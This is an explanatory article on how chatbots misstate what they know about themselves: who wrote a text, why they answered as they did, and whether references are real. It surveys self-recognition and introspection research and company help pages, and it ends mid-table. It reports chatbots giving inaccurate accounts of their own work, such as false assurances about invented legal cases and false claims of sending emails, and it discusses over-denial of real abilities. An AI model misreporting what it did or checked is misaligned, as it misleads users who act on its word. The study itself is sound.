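# How developers try to stop chatbots overstating what they know about themselves

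## What chatbots say about themselves and why it misleads users

People mostly ask chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT about the world, but they sometimes ask whether the chatbot wrote a certain text, why it gave a certain answer or whether the references it listed are real. A *self-knowledge claim* is a chatbot's statement about itself, including what it wrote, why it answered as it did, what it can do or whether it checked something. "I can read PDF files" is an example. Chatbots word these claims as confidently as their other answers, though the claims often aren't based on any record or lookup.

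Questions about the chatbot itself are a small part of chatbot use. *How2Everything* (2026) cites an analysis by Chatterji and colleagues in which "Asking About the Model" accounts for 0.4% of ChatGPT conversations. In two public collections of chat logs, whose users differ from ChatGPT's, the share is between 1.1% and 4.7%. If the 0.4% share also held for messages, it would amount to about ten million of the more than 2.5 billion daily messages reported in United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. The category probably misses many such questions, like a shopper's "why that one?" halfway through a conversation about laptops.

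### Three invented exchanges

A teacher pastes a pupil's essay into a chatbot and asks, "Did you write this essay?" The chatbot replies that it did, and adds that the even paragraphs are typical of its style. It composed this reply from the pasted essay and from general patterns in how people answer such questions, but the teacher believes it searched its past work and found the essay there. OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* warns users that these answers are not reliable evidence of authorship.

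A shopper asks a chatbot why it recommended a particular laptop, and it replies that it weighed battery life against price because he had mentioned travelling. He takes this as an account of how the chatbot reached its recommendation. The reply may well be a good argument for the laptop, but the order of some search results, or an instruction from the shop that runs the chatbot, could equally have caused the recommendation.

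A student who has received six references for a term paper asks the chatbot, "Are these references real?" It replies that all six are in the major databases, and she assumes it has looked them up. Unless the product ran a search at that moment, it has not, and the same process that wrote the references also wrote the assurance. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) recounts how New York lawyers received this kind of assurance when they asked ChatGPT to confirm cases it had invented.

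### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot runs on a language model, which takes in a sequence of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability falls on "Paris". After "Did you write this essay?", it may fall 60% on "Yes" and 40% on "No". If the software draws at random in proportion to these probabilities, about four in ten teachers who ask about the same essay will get "No". *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) treats the difference between the learned probabilities and any one sample from them as basic to understanding these systems.

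The probabilities come from training. A developer first adjusts the model's *weights*, the numbers inside it, so that it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. Further training on example answers and human ratings changes the weights to make helpful-sounding replies more likely. After that, the weights stay fixed while people use the model, so an essay it wrote last Tuesday leaves no trace in them unless the developer later trains on the logs.

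People use a product built around the model. The developer places a *system prompt*, a set of instructions and facts, ahead of the conversation for the model to read. The product may also run web searches, call other programs, store notes about the user and filter the text. These additions matter a great deal, and Lin counts "just autocomplete" among the misconceptions because it leaves them out. GeneGPT, a system that connects a model to genomics databases, scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Similarly, a chatbot can give a sound answer to "Are these references real?" if the product looks them up.

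The model has only its weights and the text that the product feeds it, and much of what happens in the product is recorded in neither. Lin describes the official app for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, in which filters on the company's servers interrupt or overwrite replies on politically sensitive topics. A user who asks that chatbot why its reply vanished is asking about an event outside the model. The system prompt is less clear-cut because the model does read it. In February 2025 Fortune (2025) reported that someone at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had added a line to the system prompt of its chatbot Grok, telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Grok could in principle have repeated that line to a user, but it could not have learned from the prompt that, as an xAI engineer later said, an employee had made the change without asking anyone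 for confirmation. A few months later Grok gave users conflicting explanations of its suspension from the platform X, according to AFP's *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* (2025).

Memory causes the most confusion, partly because the word covers three things. Lin separates what training left in the weights, what is in the current conversation, and what the product stores elsewhere, such as logs and user profiles. Software copies selected pieces of this stored data into the model's input, and the model has no access to the rest. People who confuse the three end up believing that a chatbot remembers either everything about them or nothing. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) found this confusion among its participants. Some thought memory ended with the chat window, others thought it was an extension of the training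 data, and many said they did not know how it worked. The teacher's question makes sense if a chatbot has one big memory of everything it ever wrote.

### Authorship, cause and citations

Most of the trouble comes from three kinds of self-knowledge claim, and each lacks a different thing.

An *authorship question* is whether this chatbot, or any AI, wrote a particular text. A chatbot that says "Yes, I wrote that wedding speech" is answering one, usually without a record of who wrote the text. The question is easy if the speech appears earlier in the same conversation, because the conversation is the record, but a speech pasted in from elsewhere comes with no such record.

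Claims about what caused an output are harder to judge. A *causal self-explanation* is a chatbot's account of what inside it, or in the system around it, produced an earlier output, as in "I suggested the pasta because you said you were in a hurry". The newsletter One Useful Thing, in *How to Get an AI to Lie to You in Three Simple Steps*, warned early on that asking a chatbot for its reasons is natural but guarantees a lie. "Lie" is too strong if the program has no true account to conceal. Sarkar argues more precisely that when a user asks for an explanation of an output, the model simply runs again and predicts more tokens, so the explanation cannot reflect facts about the first run, such as the activity inside the network, unless they are available to the second. The argument depends on that condition, and experiments on *introspection* (a model's reporting on its internal state by using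 that state) have since made it an open question whether models meet it.

The third kind concerns citations, as when a chatbot says "Yes, that article is in the March issue" without having looked it up. A source can also exist without backing the sentence it is attached to. *Citation support* means that the source exists and backs the sentence.

Users get little warning of any of this. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out that a chatbot's explanation is meant to justify its answer and may not describe how the model arrived at it. Users can't tell from the text whether it does. In the paper's experiment with 308 people, explanations made participants more likely to accept both right and wrong answers.

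Users can also get a false impression of what a chatbot has checked without asking it. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed eight young Americans mock-ups of chatbot screens. One took a statement of high confidence to mean that the system had "double-checked" and that she didn't need to. Another said that a link made it seem as if "they actually went in and did research". Eight interviews are too few to show how common such readings are. But when the same researchers surveyed 1,000 US users, they found that asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common ways of checking an answer, well behind looking things up online. Labels and links may therefore mislead more people about what a chatbot has checked than direct questions do.

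### Reliance

A false claim does harm when someone acts on it. *Reliance* means acting on or adopting a chatbot's answer, whether or not the user claims to trust it. A cook who says chatbots are untrustworthy but sets her oven to the temperature one gave her is relying on it.

*Over-reliance* is accepting a wrong answer, as when the teacher fails a pupil who wrote his own essay. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also counts inappropriately handing a decision to an AI system, and gives the example of a doctor who accepts a wrong AI diagnosis without checking it against the symptoms. *Under-reliance* is rejecting a right answer, as when the student strikes out a genuine reference because she has heard that chatbots invent them. Researchers have studied under-reliance less, but *The Decision to Verify* (2026) argues that it can do as much harm.

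*Appropriate reliance* means following advice that is right and rejecting advice that is wrong. For example, a shopper relies appropriately on a chatbot by accepting its correct figure for a laptop's weight and rejecting its wrong figure for the battery. Appropriate reliance requires the ability to tell good advice from bad, as well as good results. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) observes that people who accept everything from a highly accurate system will score well while merely complying with it.

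People find this difficult even with plain facts. In June 2024, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer factual and arithmetic questions with ChatGPT. Participants ended up agreeing with its first answer in 33 of 34 cases when it was right, and in 9 of 13 when it was wrong. On a seven-point scale, their average confidence was 6.15 for the wrong answers they accepted, slightly higher than the 5.97 for the right ones. They then tried follow-up prompts, which could include asking ChatGPT how confident it was or why it might be wrong. They submitted the same answer again in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. The numbers are small, and Kim and colleagues offer them only as context. None of the tasks asked about authorship or causes, so the study applies to self-knowledge claims only by analogy.

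The problem may well be worse for questions about authorship. Suppose a teacher asks a chatbot whether each of 100 essays came from a chatbot, that 20 of them did, and that it replies "yes" to 70% of essays regardless of who wrote them. She will get a "yes" for 14 of the 20 chatbot essays and 56 of the 80 that pupils wrote. Only 14 of the 70 "yes" replies are right, which is one in five, the same as the share of chatbot essays in the whole set. A "yes" therefore gives her no evidence of who wrote an essay, and if she acts on it she will accuse 56 innocent pupils. Reading the replies more critically would not help, because nothing in them separates the 14 from the 56. Either the replies have to change or she needs another way to find out who wrote the essays.

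### Where a developer can act

The developer can write text outside the conversation, including help pages and *notices* (fixed text on the screen, such as a line under the chat box). The developer could use a notice to tell the teacher that the chatbot cannot recognise its own writing. A notice is cheap and the developer controls every word, but the chatbot may keep replying "yes" directly above it, and the teacher has to read the notice and believe it over the reply.

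Developers can influence the reply itself through the text the model reads. For example, they can state in the system prompt that the product keeps no searchable record of past outputs, which makes "I can't tell" the likely reply when a user asks about them. A reply that the model does not know or cannot tell, given in place of an answer, is called an *abstention*. The developer has to keep the statement accurate as the product changes, and models do not always follow their instructions.

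Training can make a model more likely to abstain without such an instruction in its prompt. It costs more, and because it changes the model itself, it affects every product built on that model, including one that keeps a record and could have answered.

Developers can also build a feature that lets users check where an output came from without relying on the model's account of itself. A *provenance record*, which software creates as the system runs, shows the output's source or the steps that produced it. For example, a link lets a student open the source article. However, someone has to build the feature, and users have to look at it.

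### Saying too little

A chatbot is also wrong if it denies having anything useful to say about its own behaviour. Sarkar proposed a disclaimer for explanations in which the chatbot calls itself "incapable of explaining my own behaviour" before offering arguments for and against its answer. Later results make that wording look too sweeping. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers helped other models predict what the explaining models would do in related cases, and for the best performers corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found a gain for human participants too. However, an explanation can help with prediction without being a true account of causes, and *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) warns against treating self-explanations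 as direct access to a model's reasoning.

*Over-denial* is when a chatbot denies having an ability or knowledge that it has. For example, a chatbot with web search switched on says it can't go online, or one that drafted a cover letter a minute ago says it can't know who wrote it. The user then gives up on a search that would have worked, or learns to ignore the chatbot's disclaimers, including the true ones. The same sentence can be true in one product and false in another, since "I can't look that up" is an over-denial only if the developer has turned on search.

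## Deciding what a chatbot can truthfully say about itself

To stop a chatbot overstating what it knows about itself, a developer needs a true statement to replace the false one. A blanket "I cannot know" is not a reliable replacement, because it may deny knowledge or an ability the chatbot has, depending on the product and the date. For example, "I can't tell whether an AI wrote this" was a fair statement for most chatbots in 2025, but it was wrong for the best ones by the end of 2026.

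### Did you write this essay?

Researchers have two ways to test whether a model recognises its own text. In a *paired test*, the model sees two texts and tries to pick the one it wrote. In a *single-text test*, it sees one text and answers yes or no, as when a teacher pastes in an essay and asks a chatbot whether it wrote it.

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested whether GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 could recognize their own summaries of news articles, both in pairs and one at a time. They used 1,000 articles from each of two collections, and every article also had a human summary. In the paired test, GPT-4 picked its own summary 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. All three models did worse when shown one summary at a time. GPT-4 denied writing almost all of them, including its own, while GPT-3.5 and Llama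 2 tended to claim whatever they saw.

Later studies suggested that models in paired tests often chose texts for reasons other than recognizing their own work. In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) had models write questions meant to tell them apart, like a bank's security questions, and found no consistent self-recognition in ten models. The models tended to choose the answer they rated best, whoever wrote it. Length can also help a model identify its own text. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024), the model lost most or all of its ability to tell its own text from other models' text when the texts had similar lengths, though it could still tell its own text from human writing.

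In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested whether ten models could recognise their own writing. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, then judged, one text at a time, whether it had written each of the 1,000 texts of each length. Only one text in ten was the judging model's own, so a program that always answered "no" would be right 90% of the time. The models' average accuracy was 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones. When they had to name the writer from a list of all ten models, they were right between 10% and 11% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. On the long texts, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, though those families had written only 40% of the texts.

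The models wrongly claimed some texts and wrongly denied others. GLM-4.5 claimed nearly half of all the texts. GPT-5 claimed almost none, and in one case its written reasoning cited uncertainty as the reason to answer "no". But "no" is false whenever GPT-5 did write the text. An uncertain model should abstain, which a yes-or-no test does not allow. A developer who tells a chatbot never to claim authorship without proof may likewise get one that wrongly denies its own work.

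Results for computer code are similar. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) had five models solve programming exercises and then judge, one solution at a time, whether they had written it. A third of the solutions each model judged were its own. The models were scored by *balanced accuracy*, which averages the share of its own solutions a model correctly identifies and the share of other solutions it correctly rejects. The five models scored between 49% and 58%, while a model that always answered "no" would score 50%.

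The paired scores in that study varied far more. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked its own code 83.9% of the time against DeepSeek's but only 31.5% of the time against GPT-5's. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the 31.5% means it systematically mistook GPT-5's code for its own. Most of the models were picking the longer solution. Across 14 pairings, a model's accuracy had a correlation of 0.93 with how often its own solution was the longer one.

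The text can still carry traces of its author. Barkhordar and Thapa also trained a simple classifier, which attributed most pairs of solutions well above chance even after they removed comments and renamed variables. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) found that a classifier could tell a model's own news summaries from human ones using the model's *activations*, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. Outside software can therefore detect a signal that doesn't show up in the model's answer.

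### From a pair of texts to a single essay

In a paired test, exactly one of the two texts is the model's own, so the model only has to judge which looks more like its work. A simple rule such as "pick the longer one" is enough if the model tends to write at length. When a teacher asks a chatbot whether it wrote an essay, there is only one text, and the chatbot may not have written it. The chatbot therefore needs a cut-off for how closely the essay must resemble its own writing, and GPT-4's cut-off led it to deny writing nearly every text it was shown.

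A simple calculation estimates how much accuracy falls when a model has to recognize its own writing in single texts instead of pairs. Suppose the model scores every text for resemblance to its own writing, and the scores for its own texts and for other texts follow bell curves with the same spread and averages *d* standard deviations apart. Its accuracy on pairs is then Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and its best possible balanced accuracy on single texts is Φ(*d*/2). GPT-4's 73.5% accuracy on pairs corresponds to a *d* of about 0.89, which gives a best possible balanced accuracy of 67% on single texts.

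If this model is given 100 essays, 20 of which it wrote, it answers "yes" to about 13 of those 20 and to about 26 of the 80 that pupils wrote. Only one "yes" in three is right. A chatbot answering at random would be right one time in five, so this is better, but a teacher who relied on it would still accuse about 26 innocent pupils. These figures also assume that the cut-off is in the best place.

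### Newer models recognise AI writing

In May 2026 people mocked the literary magazine Granta for asking Claude whether AI had written a story it had published. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier models need only one text* that the magazine asked just a few months too early. They gave 72 models one document at a time, with no web access or other tools, and asked whether a person or an AI had written it. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o (from 2024) got 55% right, GPT-5.2 (from 2025) got 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2 got 94%.

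Ten of the models also judged a larger set of more than 36,000 documents. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the texts that were entirely AI-written and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written ones, about the same as Pangram, a commercial detector. In a separate test, Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

These results make "no AI can recognise AI writing" an over-denial for the leading models. A notice that the chatbot cannot recognise its own writing, which would have been accurate for the models in Bai and colleagues' study, could now be wrong too. But the teacher asked whether this chatbot wrote the essay, and matching its style to a company's cannot settle that, because many products run on the same model and other models can write alike. For example, the detectors mostly mistook text by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company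 Moonshot, for Claude's. The detectors also seem to have relied little on recognising their own text. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both gave Sol's stories higher AI scores than Opus's, which suggests that they were applying general knowledge of how AI prose looks.

Even the broader verdict, that some AI wrote the essay, is less secure in a classroom than the headline figures suggest:

- Pupils often revise their own drafts with AI. When a person had supplied the ideas and an AI had written or polished the prose, Fable 5.2 judged the prose correctly 81% of the time, against at least 96% for the other combinations. (The benchmarks count a text as AI prose after very light editing, so some of these errors are arguable.)
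- On news articles that appeared after the models' release, the leading models flagged between 0.5% and 5% of those that Pangram judged human. Some may really be AI-written. If the 5% were all errors and carried over to schools, a teacher with 80 honest pupils would accuse four of them.
- Desai and colleagues used a long prompt that told the model to list features of the text, quote evidence for each and weigh it. "Did you write this?" asks for none of that work.

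What a chatbot can truthfully say also depends on the model it runs on. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open model that a small developer might choose, misjudged the prose of about 14% of the fully human documents in the sample. A developer has to test the product's own model with the question users actually ask before choosing between "I can't tell from the style" and "this looks AI-written, though I may be wrong".

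Models can misidentify who wrote a message in the current conversation, even though the product labels each message by sender and the model reads the labels. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) asked 25 models whether the assistant, the user or the system wrote the message just before the question. A model passed if it named itself as the author at least ten percentage points more often for its own messages than for anyone else's, and seven passed. The product's software always has a record of who sent each message, so the developer doesn't have to rely on the model for the answer.

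### Why did you say that?

Sarkar makes the clearest argument that a chatbot can never answer this question truthfully. He starts from the premise that an explanation is only another run of the model. A true explanation would have to refer to the training data, weights or activations behind the first run, and a second run without access to them could do so only by luck. He argues that asking for the answer and the explanation in one prompt may improve the answer, but still doesn't ground the explanation in the mechanism. He calls such texts "exoplanations" because they stand outside the thing they are supposed to explain.

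The argument is valid, but its premise about access is doubtful for *transformers*, the networks that run today's chatbots. A transformer processes text in layers and computes activations for every token at every layer. When it predicts a new token, it can use the activations of earlier tokens through a mechanism called *attention*. Software normally stores the values attention needs, and if it doesn't, running the same text through the same weights produces practically the same values again. So when a shopper asks "why that laptop?", the model can still use the activations from its recommendation to predict its reply. Calling this "another run" is misleading, since the later computation uses results from the earlier one.

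The model loses access to its earlier activations when the conversation ends. If the shopper pastes the recommendation into a new chat, the model computes new activations from the pasted words, without the discussion that led to them. Even within one conversation, the model may explain its recommendation without using the earlier activations, and instead give the reasons people usually give for buying laptops. Experiments are needed to find out whether models do use their earlier activations.

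### Planting a thought

A model's true report of an internal state can read exactly like an invented one, so talking to the model can't show which it has given. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, addressed this problem by creating internal states himself. He asked models from Anthropic, where he works, to "tell me about" a word such as "dust", recorded their activations and subtracted the average activations for other words. He used the difference as a pattern representing the concept. He then told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into it, added the pattern to its activations and asked whether it detected an injected thought.

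A trial counted as a success only if the model named the right concept and had reported a thought before using the word, so that it could not have read the answer off its own output. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the layer and strength that worked best. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released models claimed to detect anything.

Another of his experiments bears on Sarkar's premise. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's side of the conversation and then asked the model about it. The model answered that the word was an accident. When he repeated this after adding the "bread" pattern to the activations that came before the word, the model answered that the word was intended. The text was the same both times, so the change in the reply must have come from the activations. This shows that a model's account of an earlier output depends,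 at least sometimes, on its activations before that output.

A model that sometimes detects an injected thought is still far from being able to explain why it recommended a laptop. Most trials failed, even under the best settings. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, 2 of 50 replies suggested introspection. The successful replies also described how the thought felt, but he could not verify those descriptions, and the model may have made them up.

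### What the reports track

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, have since repeated the experiment on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, between 3.6% and 53.9% of Qwen's coherent replies reported an injection, but at most 13.9% named the right concept. Of 4,733 wrong guesses from Qwen, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the models could partly identify the planted concept, they should at least have guessed related words. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that these models detect that something is off and then make up what it is. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) is consistent with this, since it traces detecting an injection and naming it to different circuits in different layers.

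They also asked Qwen questions whose answer was plainly no. Under injection, at one of the settings where it did best, Qwen agreed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It answered "yes" more often than that when asked about injections, so a general drift towards "yes" doesn't explain the whole effect. But no one can tell from a single "yes" whether that drift caused it.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that in Lindsey's design, "someone altered my activations" and "something here is odd" are true on exactly the same trials. They added trials that left the activations alone but put an odd instruction in the prompt, telling the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reported injected thoughts on these trials too. When the models were given a separate answer option for tampering with the text, Llama performed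 near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues could not run these tests on Claude, because outsiders cannot alter its activations.

They also re-examined experiments in which models predict labels that researchers derive from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well or better, so a model could succeed at this task without access to its internal states. They conclude that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, which is a weaker claim than that models lack it. Part of Lindsey's result still stands. Only the activations changed in his injection trials, so the activations did affect the reports. But it doesn't follow that the reports describe the internal state, as a causal self-explanation must.

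In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (November 2026), Rubin, Timmel and colleagues examined how hard these tests are. They showed a model nine numbered sentences, disturbed its activations during one of them and asked it which one. They also trained a *linear probe*, a very simple classifier, to find the disturbed sentence from the activations. Early in the training of OLMo 3 32B, an open model, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance, 11.1%. By release, the model's accuracy had reached 89.6%.

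A developer should not read a high score on such a test as a sign that the chatbot can explain a recommendation, because the task requires little. The disturbance leaves a mark that even random weights carry forward, so a model can learn to report it without any wider ability to inspect its own computation. With the same settings, the probe scored 37.2% on an untrained network, compared with 11.3% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. The released model's score was also fragile, falling from 89.6% to 37.7% when a slightly later layer was disturbed.

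### What self-reports get right

Models can predict some of what they will do. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models whether they would refuse each of 300 requests, on topics such as weapons and fraud, and then made the same requests in fresh conversations. The predictions were right between 80.0% and 95.7% of the time, depending on the model. Accuracy fell to between 56% and 79% for requests that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. A model could make these predictions from general knowledge of what chatbots refuse, without introspection, but that hardly matters to the user. A chatbot that can correctly predict nine times in ten whether it will refuse understates what it knows about itself if it says "I have no way of knowing whether I'd help with that."

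Self-reports can also become accurate as a by-product of other training. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model to choose products for fictional characters with hidden preferences, such as how much one of them cares about a washing machine's noise. They never trained it to describe those preferences. Partway through training, the model's choices matched the hidden preferences well (a correlation of 0.82), but its descriptions matched its choices only weakly (0.25). Later in training, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83.

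Both versions made good choices and could describe them in numbers, but only the later version did so with much accuracy. A user could not have told from a single description which version had produced it. Atkinson and colleagues could tell the versions apart by examining their internals, because in models with accurate reports the parts that mattered for choosing overlapped more with the parts that mattered for describing. Developers can also train for accurate reports directly. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) trains models to report accurately on outside suggestions that sway their answers, and claims "accurate self-attribution, not introspection".

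When a user asks a released chatbot in ordinary use why it gave an answer, it can defensibly offer reasons that support the answer, but not claim that those reasons caused it to answer that way.

### Causes outside the model

Even perfect introspection would cover only what happens inside the model. Suppose the shop's software searches the catalogue, removes out-of-stock laptops, sorts the rest by profit margin and passes the top five to the model. The system prompt includes an instruction to favour the shop's own brand. The model then recommends the second laptop on the list.

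The instruction about the shop's brand is in the model's input, so the chatbot can report that the instruction exists, unless the developer has told it not to. It would be false for the chatbot to say "I don't know of any instructions that could have affected this". The input also contains the order of the list but not the reason for it, so the chatbot could truthfully say that the laptop came second but could not report that the shop had sorted by profit. If the shopper asked how the list was sorted, the chatbot might well guess "relevance". The model never received the out-of-stock laptops, so nothing in its activations could reveal that a better one had been left out.

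The developer can sort these causes by listing what the product puts into the model's input and what the product does elsewhere, which requires no theory of introspection. The chatbot can report the first group from its input. For the rest, it needs a provenance record or a statement from the developer. The experiments above matter only for explaining how the model weighed what it read, and for now the chatbot's account of that may be wrong.

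### Are these references real?

Chatbots produce references in two ways. The model can recall a reference by predicting the author, title and year from what it learned in training. It usually gets a famous paper right, for the same reason that it completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". For an obscure paper, it may have learned only what references in that field look like, and the reference it invents has the same form as a real one. Alternatively, the product can run a search and copy the results into the model's input, and the model then writes the reference from those results.

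Asking a chatbot to confirm an answer doesn't make it look the answer up. ChatGPT named the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis in its assurance to the New York lawyers, but a search of either could not have found the invented cases. Sarkar contrasts this with Microsoft's Copilot, which gives users links to web pages. He counts such links as true explanations because they come from a mechanism separate from the model. That is slightly generous, because a link shows that a search returned the page, but the model may still have written the sentence from its weights and attached the link afterwards.

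A chatbot's recall carries some information, so a chatbot that disclaims all of it says too little. The best evidence comes from a related task, in which Desai and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 how well it knew various writers and then asked it who had written a set of anonymous texts. It correctly identified who wrote 92% of the stories by writers it had said it knew well, but fewer than 2% of the texts by people it had said it did not know at all. The study did not test references, but if the same pattern holds for them, a chatbot could usefully say that it is fairly sure of one reference and unsure of the other five. It would still have to add that it had not looked any of them up.

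With search switched on, the chatbot can say more, but only about what the search covered. Finding a title in a library catalogue shows that the work exists, but the chatbot has to read the relevant passage to confirm that it supports the claim. A failed search is weaker evidence that a work doesn't exist, since the database may not hold the journal. "I found five of the six and have read only their abstracts" is less reassuring than "all six check out", but it lets a student see what still needs checking.

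The table below gives replies that a developer could adapt. "Tools" here means a searchable record of past outputs for authorship, a provenance record for causes and a working search for citations. (Watermark detection, where it exists, is a further tool for authorship.)

| Question | Accurate answer without tools | Accurate answer with tools | Over-denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did you write this essay? | For pasted text: "I have no record of who wrote this. Any view I give rests on style and could be wrong." For text from this conversation: "Yes, I wrote it earlier in this chat." | "I searched this product's saved outputs and found a matching text," or "I found no match, but someone may have edited the text or used another chatbot." | "No AI can recognise AI writing," from a model that does so reliably in tests; "I can't know who wrote that," about a letter it drafted a minute ago. |
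| Why did you recommend this laptop? | "These points support the choice, and my instructions mention the shop's own brand. I can't confirm which of them produced the recommendation." | "The record shows a stock filter, then a list sorted by profit margin, then my recommendation. It doesn't show how I weighed the laptops on the list." | "I have no information about anything that affected my answer," when the instructions and the list are in its input. |
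| Are these references real? | "I wrote these from memory and haven't looked them up. I'm more confident of the first than of the others." | "I found five of the six. I read the relevant passage in two, and both support the sentences that cite them." | "I can't check references," when search is on; "I can't say anything about which are likelier to be real," if tests show that its confidence is informative. |

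## Writing help pages and on-screen notices

A developer who knows what a chatbot can truthfully say about itself can publish that information in a help article, a line under the chat box or a banner above it, without changing the chatbot. This works only if the text is accurate and users see it and act on it.

### How OpenAI describes authorship answers

In July 2026, OpenAI told users in *Can I ask ChatGPT if it wrote something?* that ChatGPT has no "knowledge" of what it generated, and that its answers to authorship questions "are random and have no basis in fact". By November the company had moved the topic into its general article on whether ChatGPT tells the truth. There it says that ChatGPT "can't reliably determine" whether an AI wrote a text or whether ChatGPT itself did, and that its answers "are not reliable evidence of authorship".

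The newer wording is more accurate because models don't answer authorship questions at random. In Panickssery and colleagues' single-text test, GPT-4 answered "no" almost every time, which made its answers worthless as evidence but not random. The word "random" can also mislead users about how to test a chatbot. A teacher who reads that the answers are random might ask three times, get "yes" three times and conclude that the chatbot knows in this case. "No basis in fact" is also wrong if ChatGPT wrote the text earlier in the same conversation.

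"Can't reliably determine" may still be too cautious about whether *some* AI wrote a text, since the best models in Desai and colleagues' tests usually could. It is better justified for whether ChatGPT wrote it. The passage would be better if OpenAI separated the two questions and added an exception for text from the current conversation. The most useful part of the new passage is the statement about evidence, because a teacher can learn from it what not to do with the answer without having to understand language models.

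The old sentence also appeared on a second page. In September 2026, OpenAI's *How can educators respond to students presenting AI-generated content as their own?* still called the answers random, next to an account of the company's own failed attempt at a detector. A teacher with a suspicious essay is more likely to open this page than the general one. The page was labeled as updated five days earlier, but a recent "updated" label doesn't mean anyone has rechecked every sentence. OpenAI kept the claim in at least two places, though the September and November copies don't prove that the two pages ever contradicted each other on the same day.

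OpenAI's publications conflict more seriously over whether ChatGPT can explain why it gave an answer. The help article doesn't mention this, but *A family guide to help teens use AI responsibly*, in a copy from December 2025, tells families that AI models are "very good at explaining why they did what they did". Here OpenAI itself overstates what the models can do, because their explanations may not describe what produced the answer. The guide also suggests asking ChatGPT "Are you sure?" and "Can you cite sources?", and then verifying the details elsewhere. Verifying the details is sound advice, but the questions can prompt the kind of assurance that misled the New York lawyers.

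### What Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI tell users

Google is the only one of these companies to warn users about a chatbot's account of its own workings. In April 2026, Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* included the question "Is Gemini able to explain how it works?" Google answered that Gemini "can misrepresent how it works", for example when users ask about its training or about how it cites sources and finds fresh information. The warning would help a user who wonders whether Gemini really looked something up, but it helps the shopper less, because it concerns how Gemini works in general and not why it recommended a particular laptop. The page doesn't cover authorship.

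Anthropic concentrates on what its chatbot, Claude, claims to have done. The full title of its *Claude is producing links that don't work* (March 2026) also mentions false claims to have sent emails or produced documents, and it works well because it resembles what a puzzled user would type into a search box. Anthropic explains that Claude can "hallucinate its capabilities" and that, whatever it claims, it can't use tools that aren't explicitly integrated. That condition keeps the statement true as users connect more tools. But the same sentence gives email as an example, so a hurried reader could conclude that Claude can never send one, which would be wrong for anyone who has connected an email tool.

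A second Anthropic article, *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What’s going on?*, warns that Claude can display authoritative-looking quotes that are "not grounded in fact". It tells users to review the sources Claude cites, since the originals may contain context that Claude left out. Neither article deals with authorship or causes. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Troubleshooting* listed four articles, none with a title about authorship.

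Microsoft (2026) is more explicit about citation support in its transparency note for the personal version of its chatbot Copilot. It warns that Copilot may fabricate content and may misrepresent web pages, even highly authoritative ones. A student who reads this learns that a genuine link doesn't guarantee that the page supports Copilot's claim. The note is several thousand words long but doesn't discuss whether Copilot can tell who wrote a text or why it gave an answer.

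xAI (2025) gives only a general warning in its consumer FAQ: Grok may produce inaccurate information or "hallucinations", so users should verify its responses. The FAQ dates from May 2025 and was still up in June 2026, long after Grok had given conflicting explanations of its own suspension from X. At that time X was also still describing Grok on its help page as "an early version". The FAQ does contain one useful fact about self-knowledge. After training, xAI explains, the model "does not reference or access the pre-training data", so if Grok claims to have just checked its training data, the claim is false.

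The table shows which of the three kinds of claim each company's help pages covered in the most recent copies, from April to November 2026.

| Company | Authorship | Causes | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
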